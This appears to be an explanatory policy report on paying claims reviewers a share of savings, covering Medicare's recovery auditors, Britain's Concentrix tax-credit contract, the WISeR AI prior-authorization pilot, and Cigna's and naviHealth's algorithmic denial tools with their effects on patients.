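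GAO also calculated that the recovery auditors identified $14 in improper payments for every dollar CMS paid them, while the Supplemental Medical Review Contractor identified $7. CMS paid an average of $158 per review to the recovery auditors and $256 to the other contractor. The $14 is largely a product of the contingency fee, so it is a weak argument for such fees. An auditor that earns 10 percent of what it finds will always find $10 per dollar of fees, whether its denials are right or wrong.

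Mistakes may even raise a contractor's score on this measure, because it counts the payments the contractor identified as improper, not the money Medicare finally kept. Suppose an auditor identifies $1 million in improper payments and earns $100,000, so it finds $10 per dollar paid. If appeals overturn half its denials by value, it has to return $50,000. Unless someone also removes the overturned denials from the $1 million, the auditor now appears to find $20 per dollar. The recovery auditors' fees came to only 6.9 percent of what they identified, although their contracts set fees of at least 9 percent. Lost appeals could explain part of that gap.

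The other contractor's figure is no more stable. It fell from $25 per dollar spent in 2013, which was better than the recovery auditors' figure, to $4 in 2014. Most of the 2013 result came from two studies of inpatient claims, which identified more than $160 million for less than $1 million. Without them, that year's figure would have been no more than about $3.60. Inpatient claims are lucrative to review under either kind of contract, so a fair comparison would require both contractors to review the same kind of claim.

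There was no usable figure for the regional claims contractors because CMS had unreliable data on the cost of their reviews and the contractors counted savings in different ways. Two of them counted the full amount on a provider's bill, which one contractor estimated was three to four times what Medicare would allow. A vendor paid a share of savings would have a strong interest in using that method.

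GAO did not measure how often each contractor's denials were correct, which is the biggest gap in the comparison. Its report is good evidence that a percentage fee draws reviewers toward expensive claims, but it can't show whether the fee makes them stricter when they review a claim.

Medicare had already tried a fee similar to WISeR's. Between 2012 and 2014, CMS let the recovery auditors review certain inpatient and therapy claims in 11 states before Medicare paid, and gave them a percentage of the amounts they denied. The auditors completed about 303,000 of these reviews in 2013 and 2014. CMS considered the trial a success, and GAO recommended that the agency ask Congress for permission to continue it. The health department disagreed with the recommendation, partly because other contractors already did pre-payment review. The published comparison does not include how many of the trial's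 denials were wrong.

### The British tax credit contract

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), paid tax credits worth about £28 billion a year to some 4.4 million low-income families. In 2014, it hired a private company, Concentrix, to look for error and fraud in those awards. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into HMRC's contract with Concentrix* (2017) describes in unusual detail a contractor that decided people's benefits and earned a share of the savings.

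HMRC initially paid a commission of 3.9 percent of savings, rising to 6.9 percent if savings reached certain levels. Savings included money recovered from past awards and an estimate of future overpayments prevented. HMRC was not supposed to pay for decisions that were later overturned. It chose payment by results to move the financial risk to the supplier, and the Treasury and the Cabinet Office supported the choice.

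HMRC had tried outsourcing in a short pilot in 2013, but it paid that supplier, Transactis, a fixed fee, so the pilot could not show how a company would behave on commission. The fixed fee did not guarantee good work. Transactis recommended stopping or changing 8,852 of the 16,569 awards it investigated, and HMRC's evaluation put the accuracy of its decisions at 70 percent. Transactis and Concentrix had different caseloads, so their results are not directly comparable.

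HMRC's software first picked out awards with signs of possible error, and Concentrix then chose which of them to investigate, using its own analysis and data from credit reference agencies. For example, a joint bank account could suggest that a person claiming as a single parent had an undeclared partner. Of the 3.7 million cases HMRC sent, Concentrix dropped 2.8 million and investigated 948,000. It wrote to those claimants and gave them 30 days to send evidence. During annual renewals, the claimant had to prove that the award was correct.

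The original contract also required Concentrix to find error or fraud in at least 25 percent of its investigations of undeclared partners, and to prevent an average of at least £7,350 in losses per case. A target like the 25 percent minimum is risky because nobody knows the true error rate in advance. If fewer than 25 percent of the selected claimants had an undeclared partner, Concentrix could meet the target only by choosing different cases or making wrong decisions. HMRC dropped these minimums when it revised the contract in October 2015.

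### How many decisions did Concentrix get wrong?

Like Medicare's recovery auditors, Concentrix did not refuse everyone it could. It decided about 672,000 cases, leaving the award unchanged in 564,000 (84 percent) and stopping or reducing it in the other 108,000.

Claimants asked for about 42,000 of those decisions to be reconsidered and won 35,000, which is about 85 percent of the decisions reconsidered and 32 percent of all the awards Concentrix had cut. Another 601 cases reached a completed appeal, and claimants won 80 percent of them. Concentrix told Parliament that people whose tax credits it had wrongly stopped went without them for six to eight weeks.

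The 32 percent figure only approximates the rate of wrong decisions. Claimants could send new evidence when they asked for a second look, so some of the original decisions may have been reasonable on the evidence Concentrix had. Other people may have lost an award they were entitled to and never challenged the decision. Concentrix also had a conflict of interest, because it handled most of the reconsiderations of its own decisions and lost commission whenever it reversed one. An official advisory committee pointed out this incentive in July 2016. The high rate of reversals suggests that the incentive did not stop most claimants who challenged a decision from getting it reversed, although HMRC's own staff took over part of the work that September.

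HMRC had tried to protect claimants by tying the commission to accuracy. Each month it checked a random sample of decisions and reduced the commission in proportion to the errors, so Concentrix received 90 percent of the commission if its decisions were 90 percent accurate. Concentrix met the 97 percent accuracy target in only one month. The deductions came to £2.8 million, compared with £23.1 million in commission paid over the life of the contract.

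An accuracy score of this kind can be high even when many refusals are wrong. Even if all 35,000 overturned decisions counted as errors, they would make up only 5 percent of the 672,000 cases Concentrix decided, so it could have scored 95 percent while almost a third of its cuts were later reversed. The checks also tested whether staff had followed HMRC's procedures, and a decision can follow every procedure and still be wrong if nobody has opened the evidence the claimant mailed.

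### Why the contract ended

Unopened mail was a problem. In June 2016, Concentrix's subcontractor dealt with only 32 percent of letters within 15 working days, against a target of 80 percent. By the end of August, there were more than 129,000 cases in which claimants had supplied evidence but Concentrix had not worked on the case within 30 days. Callers often could not get through. In one week that month, Concentrix left 19,000 of 48,000 calls unanswered.

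Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict this when an employer pays for one task and leaves others almost unrewarded. Opening letters and answering calls cost Concentrix money and could reduce its commission if they showed that an award was correct. The revised contract included deductions for poor service but capped them at 10 percent of commission. The deductions totalled £0.7 million.

There are other explanations, though. Concentrix's computer systems failed for 26 hours in August, as thousands of people were learning that their payments had stopped. The company was also losing money. HMRC had expected the contract to save £1.03 billion, but the final estimate was £193 million. HMRC blamed a late start and too few completed investigations, while Concentrix said there was less error and fraud to find than expected. A flat-fee company that had badly underestimated its costs might also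 have cut call center staff.

The commission rose to 11 percent of savings in October 2015, because Concentrix was earning less than planned and questioned whether to continue. Comparing Concentrix's decisions before and after the increase wouldn't isolate the effect of the larger commission, because HMRC changed the performance targets and penalties at the same time and, over the following year, cut its own team on the contract from 120 people to 42.

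HMRC announced in September 2016 that it would not extend the contract, citing poor call handling. In November, the two sides agreed to end it early. Despite the rule against paying for overturned decisions, HMRC agreed to let Concentrix keep £6.9 million for decisions that claimants had already reversed. Medicare's settlement with hospitals had similarly weakened its auditors' duty to return fees.

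HMRC paid Concentrix £32.5 million in all, or about £1 for every £6 of estimated savings. Concentrix said it lost £20.5 million. HMRC decided not to hire a replacement because it judged that the risk to claimants outweighed the savings. HMRC's chief executive questioned whether payment by results was right for this kind of public service.

The National Audit Office did not report how often claimants overturned similar decisions by HMRC's salaried staff. Without that figure, nobody can tell how many of the wrong decisions were caused by the commission and how many by rules that put the burden of proof on people who might not have received a letter. The case is better evidence that safeguards can fail, since tens of thousands of people wrongly lost money despite monthly accuracy checks, commission deductions and a ban on payment for overturned decisions.

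### Other pay experiments, and AI

Research on other kinds of reviewers also suggests that pay matters. Khan and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment in India by Duflo and colleagues, in which outside auditors of polluting firms reported more honestly after their incentives were changed to make them more independent. An earlier study of bonuses for Brazilian tax collectors tracked revenue over time but could not examine bribery or taxpayer satisfaction.

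Recent evidence is thin. In *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), people who checked test questions for flaws earned a flat payment for roughly the first 1,000 questions and later competed for a bonus. Under the bonus, cases where one reviewer caught a flaw that the other had missed became less common, which fits the idea that both were trying harder. But the project introduced random audits at the same time as the bonus, so either could explain the improvement, and the figures are preliminary.

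No published study seems to isolate the effect of savings-based pay on an AI system's decisions. The Punjab trial comes closest to isolating the effect of pay, but it studied people who could keep the bonus themselves. An AI model receives no fee, so the vendor's pay can affect its decisions only through the people who build, configure and supervise it. The earlier experiments that gave language models a business objective didn't test how those people respond to pay, because the researchers wrote the objective themselves. If a real vendor is paid a share of savings, its staff might write a similar instruction, raise a threshold or change nothing.

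## What has Medicare's WISeR pilot shown so far?

WISeR gives the public its best view yet of companies that review care with AI and earn a share of the savings. CMS has published the payment rules, and a lawsuit has made public some of its correspondence with the companies. The first months brought thousands of denials and long delays. The fee gives the companies a reason to deny requests, but several also started work with unfinished software. The evidence only partly shows how much each contributed to the denials and delays.

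### Six companies and 13 services

CMS assigned one company to each of the pilot's six states: Cohere Health to Texas, Genzeon to New Jersey, Humata Health to Oklahoma, Innovaccer to Ohio, Virtix Health to Washington and Zyter to Arizona. TechTarget's *Meet the 6 vendors participating in the CMS WISeR Model* reported the assignments in November 2025. The pilot began on January 1, 2026, and will run until December 31, 2031, unless CMS or Congress ends it sooner. It started with 13 services, including spinal steroid injections, neck fusions, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes.

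About 207,500 people in the six states used at least one of the services in 2024, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026), an analysis of Medicare claims. Nationwide, 86 percent of users had orthopedic pain treatments such as spinal injections. Skin substitutes went to 9 percent of users but accounted for 83 percent of the spending.

Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a company should normally decide a prior authorization request within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. A doctor who skips prior authorization has 45 days to send the medical records for pre-payment review, and the claims contractor denies the bill if nothing arrives.

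Medicare's recovery auditors could seek out the most expensive bills, whereas a WISeR company has to review every request it receives for the listed services, unless the doctor has earned an exemption. The fee therefore has little influence on which cases the company reviews, but it could influence how strict the reviews are.

### How CMS calculates the fee

For each denial that stands after prior authorization, CMS pays the company

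benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier.

The benchmark is the average amount Medicare paid over the previous 12 months for a visit in that state that included the service. CMS adjusts it to current prices and leaves out the patient's share of the bill. The discount is the percentage of claims for the service that Medicare's contractors denied as medically unnecessary in 2025, before the pilot began. The quality multiplier depends on the share of available quality points the company earns, mainly for accurate and timely decisions.

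The table shows the fee for a service with a $5,000 benchmark and a 10 percent discount.

| What happens | Fee |
|---|---|
| The company approves the request | $0 |
| It denies the request, the denial stands, and it has 85% or more of the quality points | $1,125 |
| The same, with 60% to 84% of the points | $1,068.75 |
| The same, with less than 60% of the points | $1,012.50 |
| It denies the request, then approves a resubmission sent within 120 days | $0 |
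| It denies the request, and the doctor later wins an appeal | $0, and CMS takes back any fee already paid |

After a pre-payment review, the calculation starts from what Medicare would have paid on the actual bill instead of from an average.

Many accounts of the pilot give an older range of 10 to 20 percent for the company's share. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the digital rights group that sued CMS for the records, still cited a maximum of 20 percent in March 2026. The rate probably became 25 percent when CMS revised the payment method in December 2025.

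The worst quality score lowers the company's fee by $112.50 per denial, and about 11 percent more denials that stand would make up the loss. The fee doesn't fall any further below 60 percent of the points, so a company with 10 percent of the points earns the same fee as one with 59 percent. The British tax authority's contract with Concentrix was much stricter on paper, because the commission fell in proportion to the errors.

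CMS does have stronger penalties. Its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a short defense of the fee, lists corrective action plans, withheld payments and removal from the pilot. A company that expects to work for Medicare until 2031 could lose far more from removal than from a low multiplier, but the threat would deter it only if it believed CMS would carry it out.

The fee varies widely between services. KFF put the average Medicare payment for a visit involving a nerve stimulator at $17,200 in 2024, so a denial that stands would earn the vendor up to $4,300 before the discount. A visit involving skin substitutes averaged $21,200, which would have meant a fee of up to $5,300. But in January 2026, Medicare cut its payment for most skin substitutes to $127.28 per square centimeter, from an average of $1,470 in 2024. If the cost of the whole visit fell in proportion, the maximum fee would drop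 to about $460 without any change to the vendor's contract.

The discount is meant to exclude savings that Medicare was already making, but it probably excludes too little. If Medicare's contractors denied 100 of every 1,000 claims for a service in 2025, the discount is 10 percent. If a WISeR company then denies 300 of 1,000, including the 100 the contractors would have denied anyway, it has added 200 denials. But the discount cuts each fee by only 10 percent, so CMS pays the company the equivalent of 270 full fees. A company that denied only the original 100 would save Medicare nothing new and still earn the equivalent of 90 full fees.

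The benchmark also counts the whole cost of the visit as saved, with no deduction for any treatment the patient has instead.

### What the fee depends on after a denial

If the company denies a request that meets the rules, whether it earns a fee depends largely on what the doctor's office does. The company loses the fee if the office resubmits within 120 days and the company approves the request, but keeps it if the office gives up. A request that arrives after 120 days counts as new, so the patient can get the treatment in month five while the company keeps its fee for the original denial.

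In Texas, Cohere approved about 62 percent of requests on the first submission and 84 percent after physician review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*, which relays reporting by Washington Post Intelligence. It isn't clear whether all the later approvals followed a resubmission, because Cohere's physicians may have approved some requests before the company issued any denial.

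If all of those approvals followed a resubmission, Cohere would have denied 380 of every 1,000 requests and later approved 220 of them. At $1,125 each, the remaining 160 denials would earn it $180,000. If no doctor had resubmitted, all 380 denials would have stood and earned it $427,500. The worst quality score would cut the $180,000 by $18,000, but Cohere could recover that if 18 more doctors did not resubmit. A company that answers late and explains its denials badly could lose quality points but also discourage resubmissions.

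CMS argues that the fee rewards getting the decision right on the first review. The company can earn only one fee per patient for a given service, however often the doctor resubmits, and it has to pay for reviewing every resubmission. That cost seems small next to the fee. If a review cost $100 (an invented figure), the 220 resubmissions in the Texas example would cost $22,000. At that price, if each reversed denial took one resubmission, the company would gain from denials on average as long as more than about 8 percent of them stood.

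CMS's argument is also weaker once a resubmission arrives, because approving it would eliminate the company's possible $1,125 fee for the original denial.

The company can also be paid for denying a request that identifies the patient and the service but lacks the clinical documents to support it. If a request lacks basic information, such as a valid Medicare number, the company dismisses it and earns nothing. Missing documents accounted for most of the improper payments in traditional Medicare, so doctors in the pilot probably send many requests without the necessary clinical documents.

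A patient can lose a lot from a denial that earns the company nothing. *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, a report from the office of Senator Maria Cantwell, who opposes the pilot, describes the case of Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mailman in Washington. His doctor recommended a steroid injection for severe back pain. The request was denied on March 4 and approved on March 30, more than seven weeks after the doctor first applied. While he waited, Edgerly could not drive or leave the house, and he canceled an anniversary cruise. Virtix should have received no fee, because the denial was reversed within 120 days. If Edgerly and his doctor had given up, Virtix could have earned a fee, and the denial would have been recorded as undisputed.

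CMS can also choose to advance companies half of the fee it expects to owe for a quarter, usually by the end of the second month after the quarter ends. CMS doesn't factor quality scores into the advance, and doctors may still have time to resubmit requests when it is paid. CMS settles the difference later, so the advance helps a company pay its staff but doesn't change what the company finally earns. Medicare's recovery auditors have to wait much longer for their fees.

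### What an exemption costs the company

Since July 2026, doctors and other providers with good records have been able to skip both kinds of review. To qualify, a provider must submit at least 10 requests in an assessment period of up to a year and have at least 90 percent approved. The exemption lasts at least a year, and the company may check no more than 10 of the provider's claims in that time. This spares the provider paperwork, but the company can no longer earn fees from the provider's requests.

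Exempting a doctor does save the company the cost of reviewing that doctor's requests. If each review costs $50 and each standing denial earns $1,125, the company gains from an exemption only if fewer than 4.4 percent of the doctor's requests would end in a standing denial. For a service that earns it $4,300 per standing denial, the threshold is 1.2 percent, so the company would usually prefer to keep reviewing doctors who implant expensive devices.

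Companies can set the approval requirement below 90 percent but not above it, which stops them from openly denying exemptions to good doctors. But they still make the decisions that determine each doctor's approval rate. A doctor with 10 requests and one denial qualifies, while a second denial lowers the rate to 80 percent and keeps the doctor subject to review. That second denial could earn the company another year of fees. Nothing in the released records shows a company denying a request for this reason. The guide doesn't specify whether an approval won on resubmission counts toward the 90 percent.

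Exemptions will make later denial rates harder to interpret. If reliable doctors send 400 of a state's 1,000 requests and have 5 percent denied, while other doctors send 600 and have 30 percent denied, the overall denial rate is 20 percent. Exempting the reliable doctors would raise it to 30 percent, even if the company were no stricter than before.

### How often do the companies deny requests?

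In September 2026, EFF published about 1,000 pages of records from its lawsuit. A March 30 status report showed that two of the companies had together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, had denied more requests than it approved.

The 20,000 denials probably affected far fewer than 20,000 patients. A doctor who resubmits can receive several denials for the same patient, and some patients need more than one treatment. Only about 207,500 people in all six states used the services in 2024, including roughly 18,600 in Washington.

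Even so, Virtix's denial rate is very high. Cohere's was no more than 38 percent on first submission, and it was 16 percent after physician review. All of these rates are well above the roughly 8 percent in Medicare Advantage. According to PYMNTS, Abe Sutton, who runs the CMS office responsible for the pilot, said the agency expected early results to differ from those in Medicare Advantage. Cohere's chief medical officer, Brian Covino, expected more approvals as doctors learned which documents to send.

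That explanation is plausible for doctors who had rarely needed permission before. The comparison with Medicare Advantage is also rough, because that figure covers many kinds of care, while CMS chose the WISeR services because it suspected waste.

Heavier overuse in Washington doesn't seem like a good explanation for Virtix's denials. KFF found that 24 of every 1,000 traditional Medicare patients in the state used the listed services in 2024, the lowest rate of the six states, compared with 43 per 1,000 in Arizona. Some treatments may still not have met the rules, and doctors in Washington may have kept poorer records, but the state wasn't an obvious place to expect the most denials.

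On March 17, CMS wrote to Virtix about "denial patterns that raise questions" and asked whether the company was following the program's guidance. Hanson's November Newsweek article, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, described this letter and others from a second release of EFF records. The letter is stronger evidence than a hospital's complaint because CMS saves money when Virtix denies a request, but it does not establish that the denials were wrong.

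Hospitals in Washington also reported denials that didn't match the clinical criteria or came without a clear reason, according to Cantwell's report. Hospitals lose income from denials, so they are not neutral. Virtix Health says in *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model* that it joined to show that prior authorization could work with "speed, accuracy, and respect for everyone involved".

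The most important figure would be the share of denials that broke Medicare's rules, but it doesn't seem to be public for any of the six companies. CMS says it regularly audits their decisions. In June, Democrats in Congress asked the agency for more data (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*).

### Delays and warning letters

CMS wrote to four of the six companies in February and March. The table combines those letters with the replies Hanson found in the released records.

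| Company | CMS's complaint | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days | It took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most of the causes |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Its online portal was not working by February 5, a month after the original deadline | No written reply in the release |
| Zyter, Arizona | It had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients | It blamed a late start and technical faults, and said it was meeting deadlines by February 28 |
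| Virtix, Washington | Some decision letters were blank or incomplete, and its denials raised questions | No written reply in the release |

CMS threatened to withhold Innovaccer's payments. In the summer, it also ordered Virtix to submit a corrective action plan for missing the three-day deadline. Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, points out that this finding concerned speed, not the accuracy of Virtix's AI. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*, an article in a newsletter critical of the pilot, claims that all six companies failed to meet CMS's standards, but the letters CMS released cover only four.

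Some responses took much longer than three days. EFF found one request that had gone unanswered for 83 days. The University of Washington's medical system told Cantwell's office in April that responses took 15 to 20 days on average, even for urgent requests, and that almost 100 of its patients were waiting for spinal injections.

A survey of 16 Washington hospitals found that waits had grown from about two weeks to between four and eight weeks. Cantwell's report describes this in one place as the time to get approval and in another as the time to complete the procedure, so the added delay is hard to measure. The hospitals also said they had hired staff and spent more hours on the paperwork.

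Medical offices in Ohio sent similar complaints about Innovaccer. One reported waiting more than a month and a half for a tracking number. Another described patients calling in tears while their pain procedures were on hold. These complaints came from a feedback form, so we can't tell from them how many patients had the same experience. PYMNTS reported that a patient in Oklahoma drove a total of 10 hours over two trips for a single injection because the new review disrupted the first visit. In *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, Tahir (2026) found doctors and patients who called the pilot "horrendous".

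Long delays would be more dangerous for some of the services CMS has considered adding. An internal plan from June 2025 listed cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances. *The Secret Plan to Hand Your Medicare Over to AI* (Wolf, 2026) reported that it also mentioned pacemakers and cardiac catheterization. The plan lists ideas for future years, and CMS has not announced a decision to add them. Congress has so far let the pilot continue, but lawmakers could use the next government funding law to stop it. The current funding law expires on December 11, 2026.

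### The fee or the rushed start?

The long waits for a first decision are better explained by poor preparation than by the payment terms. A company that earns money from denials has no obvious reason to leave a request unanswered, because it earns no fee until it makes a decision. A backlog also lowers its quality score and annoys CMS.

The released records support that explanation. CMS launched the pilot about six months after announcing it. Roughly a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned that its software would be missing some functions and that it had not fully tested the system. It blamed changing requirements and too little time for testing with doctors' offices. According to EFF, some features were still unfinished or untested in April. Zyter joined about a month after the other companies.

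Some problems came from passing information between computer systems rather than from any company's judgment. Doctors in Arizona got approvals from Zyter, but their bills were then denied because the tracking number had not arrived. To get that number, Zyter has to notify the claims contractor, which enters the request into Medicare's system and can take 24 to 36 hours to return it. Zyter was not paid for approvals, so it earned no fee from these denials.

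Innovaccer's launch plan is even harder to explain by greed alone. The company told CMS that it would automatically approve every request until its software was ready, calling this "the only path available", though it gave up a possible fee with each approval. The decision may still have made business sense, because a denial needs a clinician's review and Innovaccer could not yet process cases properly. A company with a contract that could last six years may also accept a few months without income to avoid a scandal. But a company driven only by the fee would have looked for a way to deny requests from the first day.

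The differences between companies support the same conclusion. Cohere and Virtix have the same 25 percent rate, quality multiplier and 120-day rule, yet Virtix denied more than half of its requests while Cohere approved most of its own. Something other than the payment formula must explain the gap, possibly the software, the reviewers, the doctors' records, the mix of services or the companies' experience. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that Virtix's main business was coding diagnoses for Medicare Advantage insurers, a different job from deciding whether a patient needs an injection.

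However, this comparison cannot rule out an effect from the fee. The fee could have made all six companies somewhat stricter, while other factors caused the differences between them. CMS did not include a flat-fee company in the pilot for comparison.

Faults from a rushed start can also unintentionally increase a company's fees by making denials more likely to stand. Virtix's portal let only the employee who had submitted a request see its status and documents, so nobody else in the office could follow up when that person was away. A blank denial letter doesn't tell the doctor what to correct. If a letter arrives 23 days after the decision, the doctor has 97 days left to resubmit instead of 120.

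The fee may therefore have affected how urgently the companies fixed the faults more than it affected the faults themselves. A company might fix the broken intake form first, because it earns nothing without requests, and leave the unclear denial letters until later. The public records do not show how any of the companies set these priorities. If the denial letters stayed unclear after the portals and deadlines had improved, that would be more suspicious than the confusion of the first three months.

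### Less care, but no savings figure yet

The best evidence on how the pilot changed care comes from a study in the medical journal JAMA by researchers at Brown and the University of Minnesota, summarized in Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). The study used electronic health records from 2024 through June 2026 to compare treatment trends in the pilot states with those in other states.

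Patients in the pilot states received 15 percent fewer spinal steroid injections than the researchers expected, and nearly 20 percent fewer of the other listed services in the study. The drop was larger in the first three months than in the next three. Hannah Neprash, the lead author, said the study could not yet show whether the care patients didn't receive was wasteful or necessary.

Denials, postponed treatment and requests that doctors never sent could all have contributed. Delay alone would produce part of the pattern, because moving an injection from March to April lowers the first-quarter total and raises the second-quarter total. The smaller gap in the spring could also mean that doctors had learned how to get approvals. Michael Barnett, another co-author, said doctors might be adapting quickly and the extra paperwork might change relatively little about who gets care.

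The drop is weak evidence that a savings-based fee works better than another kind of payment. Medicare's earlier review of scheduled ambulance rides also cut spending sharply, and its contractors earned no share of the savings. Yaver (2026), in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden*, criticizes the pilot but acknowledges the argument for some kind of review, since traditional Medicare's practice of paying doctors for each service can encourage them to order more.

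No official figure for WISeR's savings seems to be public. The records released by EFF include estimates by CMS's actuaries, but those are forecasts. Complete results for 2026 can't be available this year, because the payment rules require CMS to wait at least 120 days after each quarter before calculating the final fees. By early December, CMS could have calculated them for the first two quarters at most, and it can't calculate them for the third until late January 2027.

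In July 2025, CMS hoped to save about $3 billion, according to ASRA's *CMS Announces "WISeR" Prior Authorization Payment Model for Fee-for-Service Medicare* (2025). The early drop in care suggests a much smaller amount. Medicare spent about $2.0 billion nationwide in 2024 on the listed services other than skin substitutes. If the six states accounted for a fifth of that, in line with their share of the patients, a lasting drop of 15 to 20 percent would save $60 million to $80 million a year. A 20 percent drop in the use of skin substitutes would have saved about $400 million more a year at 2024 prices, but would save only about $40 million more after the price cut, which CMS expects to reduce spending on them by almost 90 percent.

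On those assumptions, the pilot would save $100 million to $120 million a year, or $600 million to $720 million over six years, before paying the companies or covering any care that patients received instead. The estimate is rough because spending per patient varies widely between the states and the drop in use was already shrinking by the spring. Someone could also easily credit WISeR with savings from the price cut, which applies in every state and which KFF expects to reduce spending far more than the pilot's reviews.

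## Do human sign-off and appeals correct wrong denials?

Buyers of outsourced review usually rely on two safeguards. A clinician must sign each denial made on medical grounds, and the patient or doctor can appeal. Either can stop a wrong denial, but signing may take about a second, and nearly nine in ten Medicare Advantage denials are never appealed.

### A signature in 1.2 seconds

In 2021, Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. His insurer, Cigna, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". One of Cigna's medical directors signed the denial letter. In 2023, ProPublica and the Capitol Forum reported that she had denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

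Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", compares each bill with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna accepts a given test or treatment. It flags the mismatches, and doctors sign the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors never saw the patients' records.

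Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It denied that PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them, and said the system existed to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also said that PxDx kept nobody from getting care, because the reviews came after treatment, but a denial at that stage can still leave the patient with the bill.

PxDx made it worthwhile for Cigna to deny small claims. Having a nurse and a doctor review a denial could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small bills. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. It estimated that it would deny 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. Reading each file properly could easily have cost more than that. Cigna keeps the whole saving, but a vendor with a 25 percent share would earn about $34 per claim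 and have even more reason to limit the doctor's time.

Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team developed the system, said it identified claims the company had a right to deny, and that reading every file would add administrative expense. That argument is reasonable when the claims are duplicate bills, but whether van Terheyden needed a vitamin D test depended on his symptoms, which a list of diagnosis codes can't capture very well.

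### Doctors who sign, and staff who have targets

naviHealth manages the care of Medicare Advantage patients after they leave the hospital. Its nH Predict algorithm compares a patient with a database of 6 million earlier patients and estimates how many days the patient will need in a nursing home. In a series for the medical news site STAT, Ross and Herman (2023) described naviHealth's original offer to insurers, which was to manage the first 60 to 90 days of care and share any savings. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought the company in 2020.

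naviHealth's formal safeguard looks stronger than Cigna's. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), naviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals. They can approve care but not deny it. If they cannot tell whether Medicare's rules cover a stay, they refer the case to one of about 122 physician medical directors, who review each case individually.

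But naviHealth required the coordinators to keep their patients' total days in nursing homes within 3 percent of the algorithm's prediction in 2022, and within 1 percent in 2023. Under the 2023 target, if the algorithm predicted a total of 100 days for a coordinator's ten patients, they could stay 101 days between them. If one patient needed five extra days of intravenous antibiotics, the coordinator could meet the target only by getting the others home a total of four days early, or by letting payment for someone's care stop.

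Former coordinators told Ross and Herman they risked being disciplined or fired if they missed the target. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her for missing performance goals, including length of stay, and for filing documents late. The company replied that the target was one of several measures and that supervisors did not apply it to individual patients. It said medical directors made every denial using Medicare's criteria and did not rely on the tool.

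Even if that is true, the target could have affected denials. Coordinators assemble the file and decide whether to press for more time, so a doctor may never hear the best argument for a longer stay. In 2021, some coordinators objected when medical directors cut off payment for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor told them that one of the doctors "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing".

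A doctor reviewed Frances Walter's case before her insurer stopped paying for her care. Walter was 85 and had a shattered shoulder, and the algorithm predicted a stay of 16.6 days. The doctor, a naviHealth medical director, cited that number in concluding that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. The insurer stopped paying on day 17, when she could not yet dress or use the bathroom without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of care. A prediction based on similar patients can be accurate on average and still be too short for those who recover more slowly than most.

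*Refusal of Recovery*, an October 2024 report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, published internal figures from UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth Group's insurance arm. They show that the insurer denied 1.4 percent of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility in 2019 and 12.6 percent in 2022. Its denial rate for all kinds of care rose only from 7.3 to 7.6 percent, so the change was not visible in the public figures.

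These figures are weak evidence about nH Predict itself because they cover admissions, which UnitedHealthcare says the algorithm did not decide. The timing is also unclear, since the subcommittee treats 2022 as naviHealth's first full year of managing these requests, while UnitedHealth says naviHealth began some of this work in July 2019. Still, the figures show that a denial rate can rise ninefold while clinicians are responsible for every final denial.

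A class action against UnitedHealth over nH Predict, filed in November 2023, may reveal more. The remaining claims concern the company's contracts with its members, which promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about whether it designed the tool to replace doctors' judgment, what savings it expected from naviHealth, and how it evaluated and paid the coordinators. The order allowed the company to withhold the source code and data. The case is still far from a verdict. UnitedHealth received permission in September to amend its answer, and the plaintiffs had until October 14 to disclose their experts, according to the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026). Humana faces a similar lawsuit over nH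 Predict, as does Cigna over PxDx.

### Do reviewers follow the machine?

No published experiment seems to have compared insurance reviewers' decisions on the same requests with and without a machine's recommendation. The closest evidence comes from early 2021, when UnitedHealthcare tested a model that sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that needed a person. Minutes obtained by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations recorded "faster handle times" and more denials. The company attributed the additional denials to reviewers finding evidence against the requests that the original review had missed.

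That explanation could be right, since software that points to an overlooked record helps a careful reviewer. But denials would also rise if reviewers treated the software's choice of cases as a hint to deny. Telling the two apart would require an independent check of the extra denials, and the minutes mention none. Another UnitedHealthcare tool, which pointed reviewers to relevant evidence, saved six to ten minutes per request. When committee members asked whether it might introduce bias, they were told that the doctor or nurse was responsible for verifying the evidence. So the company was relying on people to catch the software's mistakes while giving them less time per case.

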